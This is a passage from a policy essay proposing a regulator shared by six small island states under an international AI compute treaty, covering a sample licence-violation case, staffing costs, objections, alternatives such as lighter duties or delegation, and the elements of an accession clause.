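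2. Inspection. One of the regulator's engineers works at the site alongside the agency's inspectors. After the first day, the meters show 8,000 chips working on the run instead of 2,000. At that speed, it will exceed its licence in about a day and a half and pass the upper limit less than two days after that.
3. Violation. The regulator orders the operator to disconnect the extra chips. When the operator refuses, Island A's police enter with a warrant and cut the connection. The regulator reports to the agency, drafts Island A's answers to its questions and fines the operator, which appeals to the tribunal. Island A's prosecutor charges the site manager, who has flown home to Island D. Island D extradites him because its act contains the same offence.

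If the prosecutor had dropped the case, the regulator could not have overruled that decision, and Island A would have broken its obligations.

#### With six national authorities

Island A now needs all nine specialists itself, and their salaries may come from a budget to which the data centre contributes the most. The engineer who spots the extra chips reports to a minister who may have promised voters jobs at the data centre. Island B's officials have to register 24 chips with no experience of such equipment. The site manager may be safe on Island D if its parliament defined the offence differently or has not yet brought the act into force.

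The national version also has advantages. Island A's authority answers to a single government, and the agency knows whom to contact. Island F can pass its act two years late without harming the others.

Pooling saves only four jobs if one island hosts a data centre and each of the others needs two officials. Six national authorities would then employ 19 people, compared with 15 under the shared regulator. If three islands host data centres, three full teams and three small offices would employ 33 people. A shared regulator would employ 21, including the contact officials, if it needed three more specialists for each extra site. With only one data centre, the stronger reasons to pool are that the inspectors do not work for the host government and that all six states have the same law.

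### Four objections

#### The host state would control the regulator

Island A could threaten to leave, and its data centre might provide most of the regulator's fee income, which would give the regulator a reason to keep the company happy. The states could put the headquarters elsewhere, as in the example, and bar Island A from voting on its own site. They could also fix the data centre's fee for several years, so that the regulator would lose no income by refusing a licence.

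These rules would not stop Island A from leaving, but the other five would have a reason to watch it, because they would share the damage if the agency lost confidence in the regulator but earn nothing from the data centre. This gives the group some of the mutual suspicion that makes Euratom's inspections credible. Island A could weaken that suspicion by sharing its revenue to win support, so the founding agreement should limit such payments.

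#### One late parliament could exclude everyone

This objection is serious because the problem it describes happened in Eastern Caribbean aviation. The agency could avoid the problem by assessing each state's statutes and powers separately and the regulator's technical work once for all six states.

If Island F alone were suspended from the regime, somebody could send chips there through a neighbour, so the regulator would need the power to block transfers to a suspended member.

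#### The founders would not trust delegated enforcement

The United States and China are unlikely to rely on an unfamiliar regulator shared by six island governments, but the MIRI draft does not require them to trust national authorities either. Under the draft, the two countries would approve training runs themselves, run independent verification efforts and receive all of the agency's information. If the shared regulator missed a violation, they would still have their own inspectors on site.

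A shared regulator would also ask for less than Euratom asked of the IAEA. The islands could start by offering better local enforcement and ask for lighter checks only after a few years of good results.

The founders could also have doubts about voting. In a conference where every party has a seat, six states sharing one regulator would still have six votes, and a large power might call that unfair. The reply is that each state keeps its vote because it still has its own obligations under the treaty.

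#### Small states would become havens

If a large country refuses a developer a licence, the developer might look for a government that needs the money and cannot judge the application. A shared regulator makes this harder, because the six governments could no longer undercut one another. It could also refuse applicants whom another member has rejected, as the states that sell citizenship do. The agency's control of chip sales is another barrier, because nobody can build a data centre on an island without a chip shipment that the agency has approved.

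The chip controls would not stop researchers from settling on an island with a few laptops and working on methods that need less computing. No register would record them, so even a state without a data centre needs the criminal prohibition and an official who knows which researchers are in the country. This should be one of the easier duties on a small island, where people quickly notice newcomers.

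### Lighter duties, or a larger state

If five of the six islands have almost nothing to regulate, they might not need a regulator. The agency could suspend most duties for states without relevant computing, as the IAEA does under its small quantities protocol. Under the MIRI draft, a state without large chip clusters would already face few inspections, but it would still need the domestic agency and the statutes on research.

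Lighter duties cost less than a regional treaty and need no cooperation between neighbours. But a state can stay in the light category after its situation has changed, as Saudi Arabia did while it planned nuclear power stations. An AI version should require a first declaration and allow inspections from the start. The lighter duties should end automatically once a government grants planning permission for a data centre. In the time it takes to plan and build a 200 MW site, a government could pass an act but probably could not train a team. Membership of an existing shared regulator would give it access to trained staff.

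The other alternative is to delegate to a larger state, as Montserrat relies on the United Kingdom for aviation. One bilateral agreement could give an island access to an experienced authority within months. For independent states this has several drawbacks:

- The island would answer for decisions made in a foreign capital, without even a seat on a board, unless the treaty relieved it of responsibility.
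- The larger state might have AI companies of its own and treat their applications kindly.
- China would object if the delegate were the United States, and the reverse is just as likely. A country such as Canada or New Zealand would be less contentious.
- If the larger state left the agency, the islands would lose their regulator on the same day.

Delegation therefore suits a state that expects only one data centre and has a close partner outside the two main powers. Lighter duties suit an island with no relevant chips. A shared regulator makes most sense when several members host data centres or expect to, or own a pool of chips together. The three can be combined. For example, the four islands with nothing to declare could take lighter duties and stay members of the regulator, paying a small fee for the right to use it later.

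### What an accession clause would need

Negotiators could borrow from the Patent Cooperation Treaty's definition of "national Office" and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording on joint agreements. A clause for an AI agency might read: "A Party may designate as its national authority one that it has established jointly with other Parties, if the Party's law gives that authority the powers this Agreement requires."

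A clause of this kind would need several further elements:

1. Separate membership. Each state joins in its own name. Under the MIRI draft, the agency may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, so a group that joined as a single party could shelter six countries behind one limit.
2. Proof of law. Each government deposits the act, its regulations and the order that brought them into force. The UN's record of Micronesia's laws on weapons of mass destruction seems to include a bill that never passed, so a title and a date are not enough.
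3. A list of national duties. It names the tasks that no regional body can perform, including immunities, police entry, prosecution, seizure and asylum, and gives a contact in each state who answers at any hour.
4. Responsibility. Each state answers for its own territory. For the regulator's own mistakes, the agency could hold all the members jointly liable, as ICAO did when Iraq and Jordan shared an aircraft register.
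5. Separate assessment. The agency rates the regulator once and each state's laws individually. It suspends only the state at fault, and transfers of chips to that state stop.
6. Independent checks. The agency verifies the regulator's work on terms like those the IAEA has with Euratom.
7. Changing limits. New thresholds take effect in all six states when the regulator publishes them. National parliaments keep the right to reverse a change, but they have to notify the agency if they do.
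8. Exit. A state that leaves the regulator gives a year's notice and shows that another authority is ready. Otherwise its declared chips go off on the day it leaves, and stay off until the agency is satisfied with the replacement. The MIRI draft already has a rule for switching off chips that nobody can verify, so this would need only a cross-reference.
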